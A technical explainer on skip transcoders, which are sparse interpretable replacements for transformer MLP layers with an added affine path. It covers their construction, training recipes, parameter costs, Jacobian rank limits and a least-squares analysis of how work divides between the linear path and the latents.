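# Skip transcoders: adding a linear path to sparse replacements for MLP layers

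## MLP layers, transcoders and the reason for a linear path

A skip transcoder is a tool for mechanistic interpretability, the field that tries to explain the computations inside a trained neural network in terms a person can follow. It replaces an MLP layer in a transformer language model with two parts that run in parallel. The first is a large set of units that researchers interpret, only a few of which are active on any given word. The second is a dense matrix, with a bias, that maps the layer's input directly to its output and does some of the work that the units would otherwise have to do.

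A transformer handles text as a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words. For each token it maintains a vector known as the residual stream, and every layer adds its own output to that vector. Attention layers carry information from one token to another. MLP layers (the letters stand for multilayer perceptron) act on each token separately, and compute

$$\mathrm{MLP}(x) = W_{\text{out}}\,\phi(W_{\text{in}}x + b_{\text{in}}) + b_{\text{out}}$$

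where $x$ is the token's vector as it enters the layer, $W_{\text{in}}$ maps it into a larger hidden space, $\phi$ is a nonlinear function that acts on each hidden unit by itself, and $W_{\text{out}}$ maps the result back. In GPT-2 small, an OpenAI model from 2019 that researchers still use as a test bed, $x$ has 768 entries and the layer has 3,072 hidden units, or neurons.

Individual neurons are mostly hard to interpret. A single neuron tends to respond to many unrelated concepts, so any short label for it is wrong much of the time. The usual explanation is superposition. As Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues explain in *Circuit Tracing* (2025), a model has more concepts to represent than it has neurons, so it spreads each concept over many neurons.

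Sparse autoencoders (SAEs) are the standard remedy. An SAE rebuilds a vector of the model's activations as a weighted sum of a few directions from a large learned dictionary. The units of that dictionary, called latents, often match concepts that a person can name. But an SAE describes the network's state at one point and doesn't explain how the preceding layer computed it. *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits* (Dunefsky, Chlenski and Nanda, 2024) gives an example. Suppose an SAE latent before an MLP layer fires on Polish surnames, and an experiment on one sentence shows that it is important for some latent after the layer. The experiment establishes this only for that sentence. In other text, English surnames might have the same effect, or the Polish-surname latent might fire without the later one firing. The two latents are connected through thousands of neurons, whose response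 to a small change depends on the rest of the input.

### Replacing the layer with a transcoder

A transcoder gets around the neurons by replacing them. It is a wide, sparsely active network that learns to predict an MLP layer's output from the layer's input:

$$z(x) = \sigma(W_{\text{enc}}x + b_{\text{enc}}), \qquad \mathrm{TC}(x) = W_{\text{dec}}\,z(x) + b_{\text{dec}}$$

Each latent has an encoder vector (a row of $W_{\text{enc}}$) and a decoder vector (a column of $W_{\text{dec}}$). The dot product of the encoder vector with $x$, plus a bias, determines how strongly the latent responds. The activation function $\sigma$ sets most of these responses to zero. The few that survive scale their decoder vectors, and the sum of the scaled vectors, plus a constant, is the transcoder's output. Dunefsky and colleagues used ReLU for $\sigma$, which zeroes negative values, and minimised

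$$\mathcal{L}(x) = \|\mathrm{MLP}(x) - \mathrm{TC}(x)\|_2^2 + \lambda\,\|z(x)\|_1$$

The first term is the squared error and the second penalises activity, with $\lambda$ setting their relative weight. Their transcoders for GPT-2 small had 32 latents for every entry of $x$, for a total of 24,576, or eight times the number of neurons in the layer.

Newer transcoders mostly use one of two other activation functions, TopK or JumpReLU. TopK keeps the $K$ largest responses on each token and sets the rest to zero. This fixes the number of active latents in advance, so training needs no sparsity penalty. JumpReLU learns a threshold for each latent, keeps responses above it unchanged, and sets the rest to zero. The number of active latents can then vary from token to token, and a penalty on that number controls the average.

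On paper a transcoder looks a good deal like the thing it replaces, since both consist of two matrices with a nonlinearity in between. Ge, Zhu and colleagues (2024), in *Automatically Identifying Local and Global Circuits with Linear Computation Graphs*, ask why the nonlinearity should then be an obstacle in the one and acceptable in the other. Their answer is that sparsity gives the transcoder a hidden layer whose units are interpretable, and that the connection between two such units is a fixed number. If latent $i$ in an earlier transcoder is active with strength $z_i$, its direct contribution to latent $j$ in a later one, at the same token, is

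$$z_i \,(d_i \cdot e_j)$$

with $d_i$ the decoder vector of the first and $e_j$ the encoder vector of the second. (This leaves out a scaling by the normalization step before each layer, which researchers treat as a constant.) Only $z_i$ depends on the text. The dot product comes from the weights and is the same on every input, so the question about Polish and English surnames has a general answer: compare the two dot products. It is an answer about the transcoder, of course, and carries over to the original layer only as far as the approximation is good.

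An SAE computes its latents with the same formula as a transcoder, but it is trained to reconstruct its own input instead of the MLP layer's output. SAE latents therefore describe what is present in the activations, while transcoder latents describe steps in a computation, each with a condition that activates it and an effect on the output. Transcoder latents seem to be about as easy to interpret. In a blind rating of 50 latents of each kind, Dunefsky and colleagues judged 41 transcoder latents and 38 SAE latents interpretable.

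### Measures and graphs, with one citation as the example

In one case study, Dunefsky and colleagues picked a random latent from the ninth MLP layer of GPT-2 small and tried to work out its meaning from its connections alone. They guessed that it fires on semicolons inside academic citations. The text that activated it supported this guess, and "(Poeck, 1969; Rinn, 1984)" was among the strongest examples. This latent can illustrate the measures that recur in the literature.

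L0 is the average number of latents active on a token, measured over a large body of text. For example, the citation latent might be one of forty latents active at the semicolon after "1969". In a skip transcoder, L0 counts only the latents, not the added matrix.

The fraction of variance unexplained (FVU) measures reconstruction. At the semicolon the transcoder's output misses the layer's true output by some vector. FVU takes the squared length of that miss, averages it over many tokens, and divides by the squared error of always predicting the mean output $\bar y$:

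$$\mathrm{FVU} = \frac{\mathbb{E}\,\|\mathrm{MLP}(x) - \mathrm{TC}(x)\|^2}{\mathbb{E}\,\|\mathrm{MLP}(x) - \bar y\|^2}$$

Zero is a perfect copy, and a transcoder at one is no better than a constant.

The cross-entropy increase measures how much worse the language model predicts text when the transcoder replaces the layer. It is the drop in the log probability the model gives to the correct next token, such as "Rinn" after the semicolon, averaged over many tokens. This measure can disagree with FVU. McDougall, Conmy and colleagues point out in *Gemma Scope 2* (2025), the technical paper for a set of interpretability tools from Google DeepMind, that FVU doesn't account for how an error affects the rest of the model. An error in a direction that no later layer uses raises FVU without making the model's predictions worse.

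Automated interpretability scores replace the human rater with a language model. The model first reads passages on which a latent fires and writes an explanation, such as "semicolons in academic citations". There are three common ways to test the explanation. In detection, a judge model reads a shuffled set of passages and picks those on which the latent should fire. In fuzzing, the passages have some tokens highlighted, and the judge decides whether the highlights are in the right places. The vaguer explanation "academic citations" could do well at detection but fail at fuzzing, because it doesn't rule out a highlight on a year. In simulation, the judge predicts how strongly the latent fires at every token, and the score is the correlation with the real values. All three methods test only when a latent fires, so a latent that fires under clear conditions can get a perfect score even if its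 decoder vector is hard to interpret.

Replacing every MLP layer in a model with a transcoder gives a replacement model, which keeps the original attention layers. A replacement model for GPT-2 small may not predict the same next token as the original on the citation, because errors can compound across layers. In a cross-layer transcoder (CLT), each latent takes its input at one layer and adds to the MLP outputs of that layer and all later ones. A CLT could therefore learn a citation latent once, whereas separate transcoders might have to learn it again at several depths.

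An attribution graph traces one prompt through such a model. To build it, Ameisen and colleagues fix the attention patterns and normalization factors at their values on that prompt and add back the transcoders' reconstruction errors, so that the outputs match the original model's exactly. The nodes are the input tokens, the active latents, the candidate output tokens, and an error node for the reconstruction error at each layer and position. The weight of an edge is the direct linear effect of one node on another, which is the source's activation times a connection weight like the dot product above, including paths through attention. Up to constant bias terms, the edges into a latent add up to its value before the activation function. Dunefsky and colleagues found that the strong contributions to the citation latent came from semicolon latents at the same token, a year latent one token back,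 a surname latent two tokens back and an opening parenthesis six tokens back.

Error nodes have outgoing edges but no incoming ones, so an explanation traced back to an error node can go no further. The replacement score measures the share of influence on the output that runs through latents rather than error nodes.

### What linear work costs a sparse code

This design suits a layer whose computation is sparse, meaning that only a few conditions hold at any token and each has its own effect. The semicolon in a citation is one such condition. MLP layers may also apply fixed linear operations, which act the same way regardless of the text. For example, a layer might shrink the residual stream's component along some direction by a third at every token. The transformer's residual connection does not do this, because it carries $x$ forward unchanged, so the transcoder has to reproduce it as part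 of what the layer adds.

A plain transcoder has only its latents to do this with. To pass on a quantity $u$ that can be positive or negative, it can use a pair of ReLU latents, since

$$u = \mathrm{ReLU}(u) - \mathrm{ReLU}(-u)$$

and one member of the pair is then active at practically every token. That is one place gone from the budget of active latents. A linear operation on several hundred directions would in general take several hundred places, and a TopK transcoder with $K = 32$ has 32.

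Training therefore produces some mixture of two bad results. The transcoder fails to reproduce part of the linear work, which adds to the reconstruction error. It handles another part with latents that fire on a large share of all tokens, under no condition that would make a good label, and these take up places that could have gone to latents for citations or surnames. Latents that fire often also tend to be harder to interpret. For SAEs on Google's Gemma 3 models, McDougall and colleagues found that they score somewhat lower on automated interpretability.

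The skip transcoder adds the product of a learned matrix and $x$ directly to its output, and keeps the bias from before. This affine path is always active and has no sparsity penalty, so the latents only have to account for what a linear map misses. McDougall and colleagues also suggest that a model may spread one feature over several layers, in which case part of a given layer's work is to carry along or rotate something already present. They argue that a learned linear map describes this more faithfully than a set of new latents would.

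Both arguments assume that a fixed linear map captures a worthwhile part of what an MLP layer does. Whether it does is an empirical question, and if a layer had no such part, the matrix would contribute nothing. Another drawback is that nobody can label a dense matrix the way they can label a latent.

### Who proposed it, and two confusions of name

The idea of a transcoder predates the name. Dunefsky and colleagues credit it to two earlier proposals, "predicting future activations" by Templeton and others and "MLP stretchers" by Li and others, neither of which explored it in detail. Paulo, Shabalin and Belrose proposed the skip transcoder in January 2025 as an improvement on the plain transcoder. *Partially Rewriting a Transformer in Natural Language* (2025), from the same month, applies the same construction to one layer of Pythia 160M, a small open model, and leaves deeper analysis of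 the added linear path to future work.

The "skip SAE" in one version of the 2024 paper by Ge and colleagues is a plain transcoder, not a skip transcoder, and another version of the paper calls it a transcoder. It computes $f = \mathrm{ReLU}(W_E x + b_E)$ and outputs $W_D f$, so the input affects the output only through the latents. The "skip" in its name refers to skipping over the MLP layer, because the module's input lies on one side of the layer and its target on the other. In "skip transcoder", the word refers to a skip connection, the usual name in neural networks for a path that bypasses part of the computation, in this case the latents.

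The other confusion is over credit for skip transcoders. In the technical paper for Gemma Scope 2, which Google DeepMind (2025) announced on 19 December 2025, McDougall and colleagues cite Dunefsky and colleagues for the view that MLP layers behave somewhat linearly. They then write that they "follow the approach in the aforementioned work" in training skip transcoders. The release covers every layer of five Gemma 3 models, from 270 million to 27 billion parameters, and includes each transcoder configuration with and without the affine path. The two smallest models also have CLTs in both forms.

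Read literally, this credits the affine path to the wrong paper. Dunefsky and colleagues use plain transcoders throughout, including in the appendices, and do not list a linear path among their directions for future work. They do cite their own earlier study on "MLP linearization", which approximates a layer by its gradient on one input at a time, and this may have caused the mix-up. They deserve the credit for circuit analysis with transcoders, but the affine path should be credited to Paulo, Shabalin and Belrose, whose January 2025 proposal is missing from the Gemma Scope 2 bibliography.

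## How the affine path is built and trained

With the TopK activation function, a skip transcoder computes

$$f(x) = W_2\,\mathrm{TopK}(W_1x + b_1) + W_{\text{skip}}\,x + b_2$$

$W_1$ and $b_1$ form the encoder (written $W_{\text{enc}}$ and $b_{\text{enc}}$ in the plain transcoder's formula), and $W_2$ is the decoder. The only new parameter is $W_{\text{skip}}$, a square matrix with one row and one column for each entry of $x$. $W_{\text{skip}}$ and the bias $b_2$ form the affine path, where "affine" means a linear map plus a constant.

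*Partially Rewriting a Transformer in Natural Language* applies this formula to the sixth layer of Pythia 160M, with 32,768 latents and $k = 32$. For each token, $x$ has 768 entries. The encoder turns it into 32,768 numbers, one per latent, and TopK sets all but the largest 32 to zero. The decoder multiplies each of the 32 matching columns of $W_2$ by its number and adds the results, which gives a vector of 768 entries. Separately, $W_{\text{skip}}$ multiplies the same $x$ to give another vector of the same size. The output is the sum of the two vectors and $b_2$.

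For example, let $x = (6, 3)$, and suppose the transcoder has three latents with encoder vectors $(1,0)$, $(0,1)$ and $(1,-1)$, no encoder bias, and $k = 1$. The latents' responses are 6, 3 and 3, so TopK keeps only the first. If its decoder vector is $(0, 0.5)$, the sparse part contributes $(0, 3)$. Let $W_{\text{skip}}$ multiply each entry of $x$ by $-1/3$, which applies the shrinking operation from the earlier example to both directions and contributes $(-2, -1)$. Adding $b_2 = (1, 0)$ to these two contributions gives the output $(-1, 2)$.

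Deleting $W_{\text{skip}}$ from a trained skip transcoder would change its output, but not which latents are active or how strongly they activate. The affine path and the sparse latents affect each other only during training, when both are adjusted to reduce the same error.

### Starting values and the loss

*Partially Rewriting* initializes $W_2$ and $W_{\text{skip}}$ to zero and $b_2$ to the mean of the MLP layer's outputs, so the transcoder starts by outputting the mean on every token and its FVU is exactly one. Quirke, Shabalin and Belrose (2025) use the same initialization in *Binary Sparse Coding for Interpretability* and explain why it differs from that of SAEs. An SAE's decoder usually starts as the transpose of its encoder, which makes the SAE a rough copy of the identity function. This suits an SAE because its target is its own input. A transcoder's target is a different vector,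 so there is no particular reason to expect the transpose to bring the output close to it. Quirke and colleagues also set $b_1$ to $-W_1\,\mathbb{E}[x]$, so that every latent's response averages zero before TopK and the average input does not favor any latent.

The encoder cannot start at zero as well. Write $\delta = f(x) - \mathrm{MLP}(x)$ for the error on a token and $z$ for the vector of latent activations after TopK. The gradients of the squared error $\|\delta\|_2^2$ are

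$$\frac{\partial}{\partial W_{\text{skip}}} = 2\,\delta x^\top, \qquad \frac{\partial}{\partial W_2} = 2\,\delta z^\top, \qquad \frac{\partial}{\partial W_1} = 2\,(m \odot W_2^\top \delta)\,x^\top$$

where $m$ has a one for each active latent and a zero for the rest. The error reaches the encoder only through $W_2$, so on the first step the encoder's gradient is zero. The decoder can move if $z$ is nonzero, which requires an encoder with nonzero weights. If both started at zero, with no encoder bias, the latents would never learn anything. $W_{\text{skip}}$ has no such dependence. Averaged over tokens, its first gradient is $-2\,\mathrm{Cov}(\mathrm{MLP}(x), x)$, so from the first step the matrix moves toward whatever linear relation exists between the layer's input and its output.

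The loss in *Partially Rewriting* is the squared error alone, so it does not penalise $W_{\text{skip}}$. Quirke and colleagues trained most of their smaller models using the Adam optimiser without weight decay, so those runs also lacked the usual pressure toward small weights. The skip matrix can therefore represent the linear part of the MLP's function without a penalty, whereas representing it with latents uses up some of their limited number.

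Joint training adjusts the latents and $W_{\text{skip}}$ together, so the final $W_{\text{skip}}$ need not equal the best linear map found by ordinary regression. One could instead fit that map first and then train the latents on the error it leaves.

The training runs are long for such a small network. *Partially Rewriting* used the first 8 billion tokens of Pythia's training data, in batches of 64 sequences of 2,049 tokens. Quirke and colleagues mostly used 10 billion tokens. EleutherAI's *Sparsify transformers with SAEs and transcoders*, a training library from the group behind Pythia, sets one default learning rate for each layer's transcoder, inversely proportional to the square root of the number of latents. If $W_{\text{skip}}$ shares that rate, it trains more slowly in a wider transcoder, even though $W_{\text{skip}}$ itself is the same size.

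### The JumpReLU version in Gemma Scope 2

McDougall and colleagues use JumpReLU for the latents, with a learned threshold $\theta$ for each one:

$$z = \mathrm{JumpReLU}_\theta(W_{\text{enc}}x + b_{\text{enc}}), \qquad \hat y = W_{\text{dec}}\,z + b_{\text{dec}} + W_{\text{skip}}\,x$$

The affine path is the same as before. The loss includes a penalty that pulls the number of active latents toward a target $L_0^\star$:

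$$\mathcal{L} = \|\mathrm{MLP}(x) - \hat y\|_2^2 + \lambda\,\frac{2}{L_0^\star}\left(\|z\|_0 - L_0^\star\right)^2$$

where $\|z\|_0$ is the number of nonzero entries in $z$. (According to the technical paper, the factor $2/L_0^\star$ makes the penalty's gradient at twice the target roughly match that of the simpler penalty $\lambda\|z\|_0$. As printed, the gradient there is $4\lambda$, and a factor of $1/(2L_0^\star)$ would give the match. Since $\lambda$ is adjustable, this matters only to someone who copies the formula.) $W_{\text{skip}}$ appears in the first term and not in the second.

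The two recipes differ in several other ways:

| | Quirke and colleagues | McDougall and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Active latents | fixed number, by TopK | target number, by penalty |
| Decoder at the start | zero | random columns of length one |
| Output bias at the start | mean MLP output | zero |
| $W_{\text{skip}}$ at the start | zero | no value given |
| Decoder columns during training | any length | length one |
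| Peak learning rate | $3\times10^{-3}$ (with Adam) | $7\times10^{-5}$ |
| Tokens per batch | $2^{20}$, about a million | 4,096 |

In the Gemma recipe, McDougall and colleagues raise the sparsity coefficient from zero to $\lambda$ over the first 50,000 steps. Early in training, the latents therefore incur little penalty for doing linear work that the affine path's matrix could do, but the penalty grows later. TopK applies its full limit on active latents from the first step, unless one uses an experimental option in EleutherAI's library that lowers $k$ during training.

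The other feature is a further penalty on latents that fire often. In the residual stream SAEs of the same release, an aggressive version of this penalty removed every latent that fired on more than 10% of tokens. Such a penalty nearly rules out the pairs of latents that a plain transcoder can use to pass on a linear quantity. The affine path is then the only part of the transcoder that can apply a linear map to every token. The frequency penalty may therefore increase the benefit measured when Gemma Scope 2 transcoders with and without the path are compared.

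Both groups also fine-tune some of their transcoders with a different loss, which includes the KL divergence between the language model's original next-token probabilities and its probabilities with the transcoder in place. Gradients then reach $W_{\text{skip}}$ through all the later layers of the model. A matrix trained this way may better preserve the model's predictions, but it is no longer purely an approximation to one MLP layer.

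### Affine paths in a cross-layer transcoder

McDougall and colleagues also add affine paths to cross-layer transcoders (CLTs), under one restriction: each path runs only from a layer's MLP input to the same layer's MLP output. The prediction for layer $m$ is

$$\hat y^{(m)} = \sum_{\ell \le m} W_{\text{dec}}^{(\ell \to m)} z^{(\ell)} + W_{\text{skip}}^{(m)}\,x^{(m)} + b^{(m)}$$

The sum runs over all layers up to $m$ but includes only one affine map. Gemma 3 1B has 26 layers, so its CLT needs 26 such matrices, rather than the 351 needed for paths between every permitted pair of layers.

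The restriction also fits the model better, because the original MLP at layer $m$ depends only on $x^{(m)}$, which already includes whatever remains in the residual stream from earlier layers. A matrix from layer 3 directly to the output of layer 10 would describe a connection the model doesn't have. CLT latents do make such connections, but a reader can at least label and check each latent.

Training CLTs takes a lot of compute, so McDougall and colleagues initialize them from trained single-layer transcoders. They copy latents into the CLT starting with the earliest layers, and leave out any later latent whose encoder vector closely matches the decoder vector of one already chosen. The initialized CLT has too many active latents, so they start training with a high L0 target and lower it over 50,000 steps.

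### Adding the identity matrix

A skip transcoder predicts what an MLP layer adds to the residual stream. A change to one matrix makes it predict the residual stream after the layer. The new target is $x + \mathrm{MLP}(x)$, and

$$x + f(x) = W_2\,\mathrm{TopK}(W_1x + b_1) + (W_{\text{skip}} + I)\,x + b_2$$

where $I$ is the identity matrix. Adding $I$ to $W_{\text{skip}}$ therefore turns the skip transcoder into a "residual stream transcoder" with no further training. The latents stay exactly as they were. (A plain transcoder can go through the same conversion, but it comes out as a skip transcoder whose $W_{\text{skip}}$ is the identity.)

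The conversion is useful for comparisons with SAEs that reconstruct the residual stream, because both then have the same kind of target. The error vector stays the same, since $x$ appears in both the target and the prediction and cancels, so the cross-entropy increase is also unchanged. But FVU divides the squared error by the variance of the target, which has changed. If the residual stream has ten times the variance of the MLP output, an FVU of 0.30 becomes 0.03 without any improvement in the transcoder. Comparing FVU with a residual stream SAE also needs care because the SAE has to encode the whole vector in its latents, whereas the converted transcoder copies most of it through the identity.

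The formula also assumes that $x$ is the residual stream vector itself, but McDougall and colleagues take the transcoder's input after the normalization step between the stream and the MLP layer. If $r$ is the vector before normalization, the correct sum is $r + f(x)$. RMSNorm, which Gemma uses, produces $x$ by dividing $r$ by its root mean square and multiplying each entry by a learned scale. No fixed matrix can undo this division, because the root mean square changes from token to token. The conversion is therefore exact only if one adds $r$ directly or holds the normalization factor constant.

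### The rank argument

The earlier argument for the affine path relied on counting places among the active latents. A sharper version relies on how the layer's output responds to small changes in its input. The Jacobian, the matrix of first derivatives of the output with respect to the input at a given token, describes this response. Its rank is the number of independent directions in which the output can change.

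Take a token and let $A$ be the set of latents active on it. For any change to $x$ small enough to leave $A$ the same, the latents' contribution is

$$\sum_{i \in A} (e_i \cdot x + b_i)\,d_i, \qquad \text{with Jacobian} \qquad J_{\text{sparse}} = \sum_{i \in A} d_i e_i^\top$$

where $e_i$ and $d_i$ are the encoder and decoder vectors of latent $i$, and $b_i$ is its encoder bias. Each term $d_i e_i^\top$ has rank one, because its output is a multiple of $d_i$ whatever the input. A sum of $k$ such terms has rank at most $k$. In the Pythia transcoder, the latents respond to a small change in $x$ only through 32 dot products. That leaves at least 736 independent directions in which $x$ can move slightly with no effect on their output.

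The MLP layer is under no such limit. Its Jacobian is

$$J_{\text{MLP}}(x) = W_{\text{out}}\,\mathrm{diag}\big(\phi'(W_{\text{in}}x + b_{\text{in}})\big)\,W_{\text{in}}$$

The diagonal matrix in the middle holds the slope of the activation function at each neuron. Pythia 160M has 3,072 neurons per layer and uses GELU, a smooth function whose slope is almost never exactly zero. The product can therefore have the full rank of 768. With the affine path in place, the transcoder's Jacobian becomes

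$$J_f(x) = W_{\text{skip}} + \sum_{i \in A} d_i e_i^\top$$

and this can have full rank as well, because $W_{\text{skip}}$ can. In the example with two entries, the Jacobian changes from

$$\begin{pmatrix} 0 & 0 \\ 0.5 & 0 \end{pmatrix} \quad \text{to} \quad \begin{pmatrix} -1/3 & 0 \\ 0.5 & -1/3 \end{pmatrix}$$

and its rank goes from one to two.

There is some evidence that the limit on rank matters in practice. In *Sparse mixtures of linear transforms*, a preliminary report from Anthropic, Lindsey, Chen and colleagues compared the Jacobians of transcoders with those of the original MLP layers in an 18-layer model. They measured the cosine similarity between each pair of flattened matrices. The transcoders scored substantially lower than an alternative design with higher-rank Jacobians at the same L0, and their scores seemed to fall as the transcoders grew larger. Lindsey and colleagues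 attribute this to the limit on rank, but the two designs also differ in other ways, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of rank.

The bound doesn't limit how well a transcoder can match the layer's outputs. Oldfield, Im and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Interpretability Without Sacrifice*, note that each output lies in a $k$-dimensional subspace, and suggest that this could make the approximation worse when $k$ is small. But the subspace changes with the active set, and a transcoder with enough latents has a very large number of possible sets. Quirke and colleagues describe the extreme case, in which every input-output pair in the dataset has its own latent. Such a transcoder would have a nearly perfect FVU on that data, but its Jacobian would be almost entirely wrong. This illustrates a concern that Olah (2025), in *A Toy Model of Mechanistic (Un)Faithfulness*, raises about sparse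 replacements in general, which is that two mechanisms can produce the same outputs, just as different sorting algorithms produce the same sorted list.

Rank also doesn't measure how much each direction contributes. A Jacobian of rank 768 might have nearly all its weight in twenty directions, in which case 32 latents could approximate it well and the affine path would add little. The path can help with high-rank behaviour, but how much it helps depends on the layer.

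There is one kind of high-rank behaviour that the path cannot repair. Compare the transcoder's Jacobians on two different tokens, $x$ and $x'$, with active sets $A$ and $A'$:

$$J_f(x) - J_f(x') = \sum_{i \in A} d_i e_i^\top - \sum_{i \in A'} d_i e_i^\top$$

$W_{\text{skip}}$ has cancelled, because it is the same for every token. The difference has rank at most $2k$, which is 64 for the Pythia transcoder, exactly as it would without the path. For the MLP layer, the corresponding difference is

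$$J_{\text{MLP}}(x) - J_{\text{MLP}}(x') = W_{\text{out}}\,\mathrm{diag}\big(\phi'(h) - \phi'(h')\big)\,W_{\text{in}}$$

where $h$ and $h'$ are the inputs to the neurons on the two tokens. If the slopes of most neurons differ, this too can have rank 768. Suppose, for example, that a layer rotates several hundred directions of the residual stream in Python code and leaves them alone in English prose. A fixed matrix can apply the full rotation everywhere, or not at all, or some compromise. The 32 latents can correct the result in only a few of those directions at a time.

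Solving this problem takes linear maps that switch on and off with the input. The alternative that Lindsey and colleagues tested does this. It replaces the MLP layer with

$$\sum_t \phi(e_t \cdot x - b_t)\,U_tV_t\,x$$

where each $U_tV_t$ is a matrix of limited rank, from 32 to 512 in their best runs, and only a few of these matrices are active on any token. Oldfield and colleagues propose a related design, the Mixture of Decoders, whose components, or experts, can each have full rank. They report that a trained Mixture of Decoders tends to develop one "shared" expert, which performs a common base transformation and leaves the others free to specialise. In their view the skip connection plays a similar role. The difference is that in a skip transcoder only this shared part is a high-rank map, and everything that depends on the token is still a sum of single vectors. Those vectors are also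 what makes a transcoder convenient to interpret. Lindsey and colleagues found it harder to work out what a transform does than when it is active, and because a transform has no fixed decoder vector, they had to construct their attribution graphs in a different way.

### The cost in parameters

For a layer of width $d$ and a transcoder with $n$ latents, the encoder and decoder together have $2dn$ weights, and $W_{\text{skip}}$ has $d^2$. Ignoring biases, the path increases the number of weights by a fraction $d/(2n)$, which the table gives for four cases. The GPT-2 small row has the same number of latents as the transcoders of Dunefsky and colleagues, and the Llama row uses the dimensions in Oldfield and colleagues. *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* (2026) lists a released skip transcoder of the size shown in the Gemma row.

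| Model | Width | Latents | Encoder and decoder | $W_{\text{skip}}$ | Added |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small | 768 | 24,576 | 37.7 million | 589,824 | 1.6% |
| Pythia 160M | 768 | 32,768 | 50.3 million | 589,824 | 1.2% |
| Gemma 2 2B | 2,304 | 131,072 | 604 million | 5.3 million | 0.9% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 3,072 | 98,304 | 604 million | 9.4 million | 1.6% |

Oldfield and colleagues object that skip transcoders have "considerably more parameters" than their own design. The difference is about 10 million for Llama 3.2 3B, which is under 2% of the transcoder. Each latent has $2d$ weights, so the parameters in the affine path could instead be used to add $d/2$ latents. For Pythia 160M, that is 384 more latents on top of 32,768. An increase this small probably wouldn't make much difference, so the extra parameters alone are a weak explanation for any improvement the path brings.

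On a given token, the 32 active latents of the Pythia transcoder have 49,152 encoder and decoder weights between them. The affine path uses all 589,824 of its weights on every token, which is twelve times as many. So although $W_{\text{skip}}$ makes up only about 1% of the stored weights, it makes up more than 90% of the weights that directly produce an output, and these weights have no labels.

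## How the work divides between the affine path and the latents

In the usual account of a skip transcoder, the affine path handles the linear part of an MLP layer and the latents handle the nonlinear part. In *Transcoders Beat Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretability*, Paulo, Shabalin and Belrose (2025) say they believe the skip connection spares the transcoder "the redundant work of translating the linear map". They did not test this, and suggested that future work compare the trained path with a learned or analytically derived affine approximation of the layer.

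Latents reduce the squared error only through the nonlinear part of their output. They can also output a linear part without increasing the error, because the affine path can cancel whatever is unwanted.

### The least-squares condition

Write $y = \mathrm{MLP}(x)$ and hold the latents fixed. Finding the best $W_{\text{skip}}$ and $b_2$ is then an ordinary regression problem. At the minimum both gradients are zero, so the error $\delta = f(x) - y$ satisfies

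$$\mathbb{E}[\delta] = 0, \qquad \mathbb{E}[\delta x^\top] = 0$$

The remaining error therefore has mean zero and is uncorrelated with every entry of the input. Solving for the matrix gives

$$W_{\text{skip}} = \mathrm{Cov}(y - W_2z,\; x)\,\mathrm{Cov}(x)^{-1}$$

This result comes from applying standard least squares to the skip transcoder's formula, though Paulo and colleagues do not derive it. It holds for both TopK and JumpReLU because no sparsity penalty involves $W_{\text{skip}}$. Fine-tuning on the language model's next-token probabilities changes the loss, so the result no longer holds afterward.

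Now compare $W_{\text{skip}}$ with the matrix from a regression that ignores the latents. Let $B$ be the best linear fit to the layer's output and $C$ the best linear fit to the sparse part's output:

$$B = \mathrm{Cov}(y, x)\,\mathrm{Cov}(x)^{-1}, \qquad C = \mathrm{Cov}(W_2z, x)\,\mathrm{Cov}(x)^{-1}, \qquad W_{\text{skip}} = B - C$$

So the trained path equals the best linear fit to the MLP layer only if $C$ is zero, which requires the sparse output to be uncorrelated with the input. Training does not impose that. To see why, let $r$ be what remains of $y$ after its linear fit, and $s$ what remains of $W_2z$ after its own. With $W_{\text{skip}} = B - C$ and the best bias, the loss is

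$$\mathbb{E}\,\|\delta\|^2 = \mathbb{E}\,\|r - s\|^2$$

$C$ no longer appears, so the loss would be the same whether the latents carried a large linear signal or none, as long as $s$ stayed the same. But anyone who interprets a latent from its decoder vector is looking at its whole output, including any linear part that $W_{\text{skip}}$ offsets.

The condition does guarantee that when a skip transcoder is at its optimum, no linear function of the input can predict any of its error vector, at least on text like the training data. In contrast, Engels, Smith and Tegmark (2024), in *Decomposing The Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders*, found that a linear function of the original activation can predict about half of an SAE's error vector. They could also predict more than 90% of the error's norm. The condition doesn't rule this out for skip transcoders, because an error can be uncorrelated with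 the input and still be reliably larger on some inputs than on others.

### Average slopes

For Gaussian inputs, $B$ and $C$ have a simple meaning. Belrose and Rigg (2025), in *Converting MLPs into Polynomials in Closed Form*, show how to compute $B$ directly from a layer's weights in this case. They use Stein's lemma, by which the covariance of $\phi(h_i)$ with the input is the covariance of $h_i$ with the input, multiplied by the average slope of $\phi$ at $h_i$. Applied to the whole layer, the lemma gives

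$$B = W_{\text{out}}\,\mathrm{diag}\big(\mathbb{E}[\phi'(h)]\big)\,W_{\text{in}} = \mathbb{E}[J_{\text{MLP}}(x)]$$

so the best linear fit is the layer's Jacobian averaged over inputs. The same lemma works for a transcoder with ReLU latents. The slope of a ReLU is one when the latent is active and zero otherwise, so its average is the share of tokens $p_i$ on which latent $i$ fires, and

$$W_{\text{skip}} = \mathbb{E}[J_{\text{MLP}}(x)] - \sum_i p_i\,d_i e_i^\top$$

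A latent that fires on one token in a thousand takes a thousandth of $d_i e_i^\top$ away from the affine path, while one that fires on half of all tokens takes half. If the latents are still doing linear work, the ones that fire often are the first place to look. Rare latents can also add up because there are so many of them. With 32,768 latents and 32 active at a time, the average firing rate $p_i$ is only 1/1,024, but the $p_i$ sum to 32.

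Real activations are not Gaussian, and under TopK, whether a latent is active depends on the other latents' responses as well as its own. The formula therefore shows roughly how the linear part of the computation divides between the affine path and the latents, but it doesn't give exact values for a trained transcoder.

### A single ReLU as an example

Let the input be one number $x$ from a standard normal distribution, and let the layer to be replaced be $y = \mathrm{ReLU}(x)$. Any ReLU splits into

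$$\mathrm{ReLU}(x) = \frac{x}{2} + \frac{|x|}{2}$$

The second term takes the same value at $x$ and $-x$, so it is uncorrelated with $x$, and the best linear fit has slope 1/2. The linear term has variance $1/4$ and the second term has variance $(1 - 2/\pi)/4 \approx 0.091$. The linear term therefore explains $0.25/0.341$, or about 73%, of the total variance. By this measure, the function is mostly linear, even though it has a sharp corner at zero and outputs zero for half of its inputs.

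The table lists several ways to build a skip transcoder for this layer out of ReLU latents.

| Affine path | Sparse part | L0 | FVU |
|---|---|---|---|
| $x/2$ plus a constant | none | 0 | 0.27 |
| $0$ | $\mathrm{ReLU}(x)$ | 0.5 | 0 |
| $x$ | $\mathrm{ReLU}(-x)$ | 0.5 | 0 |
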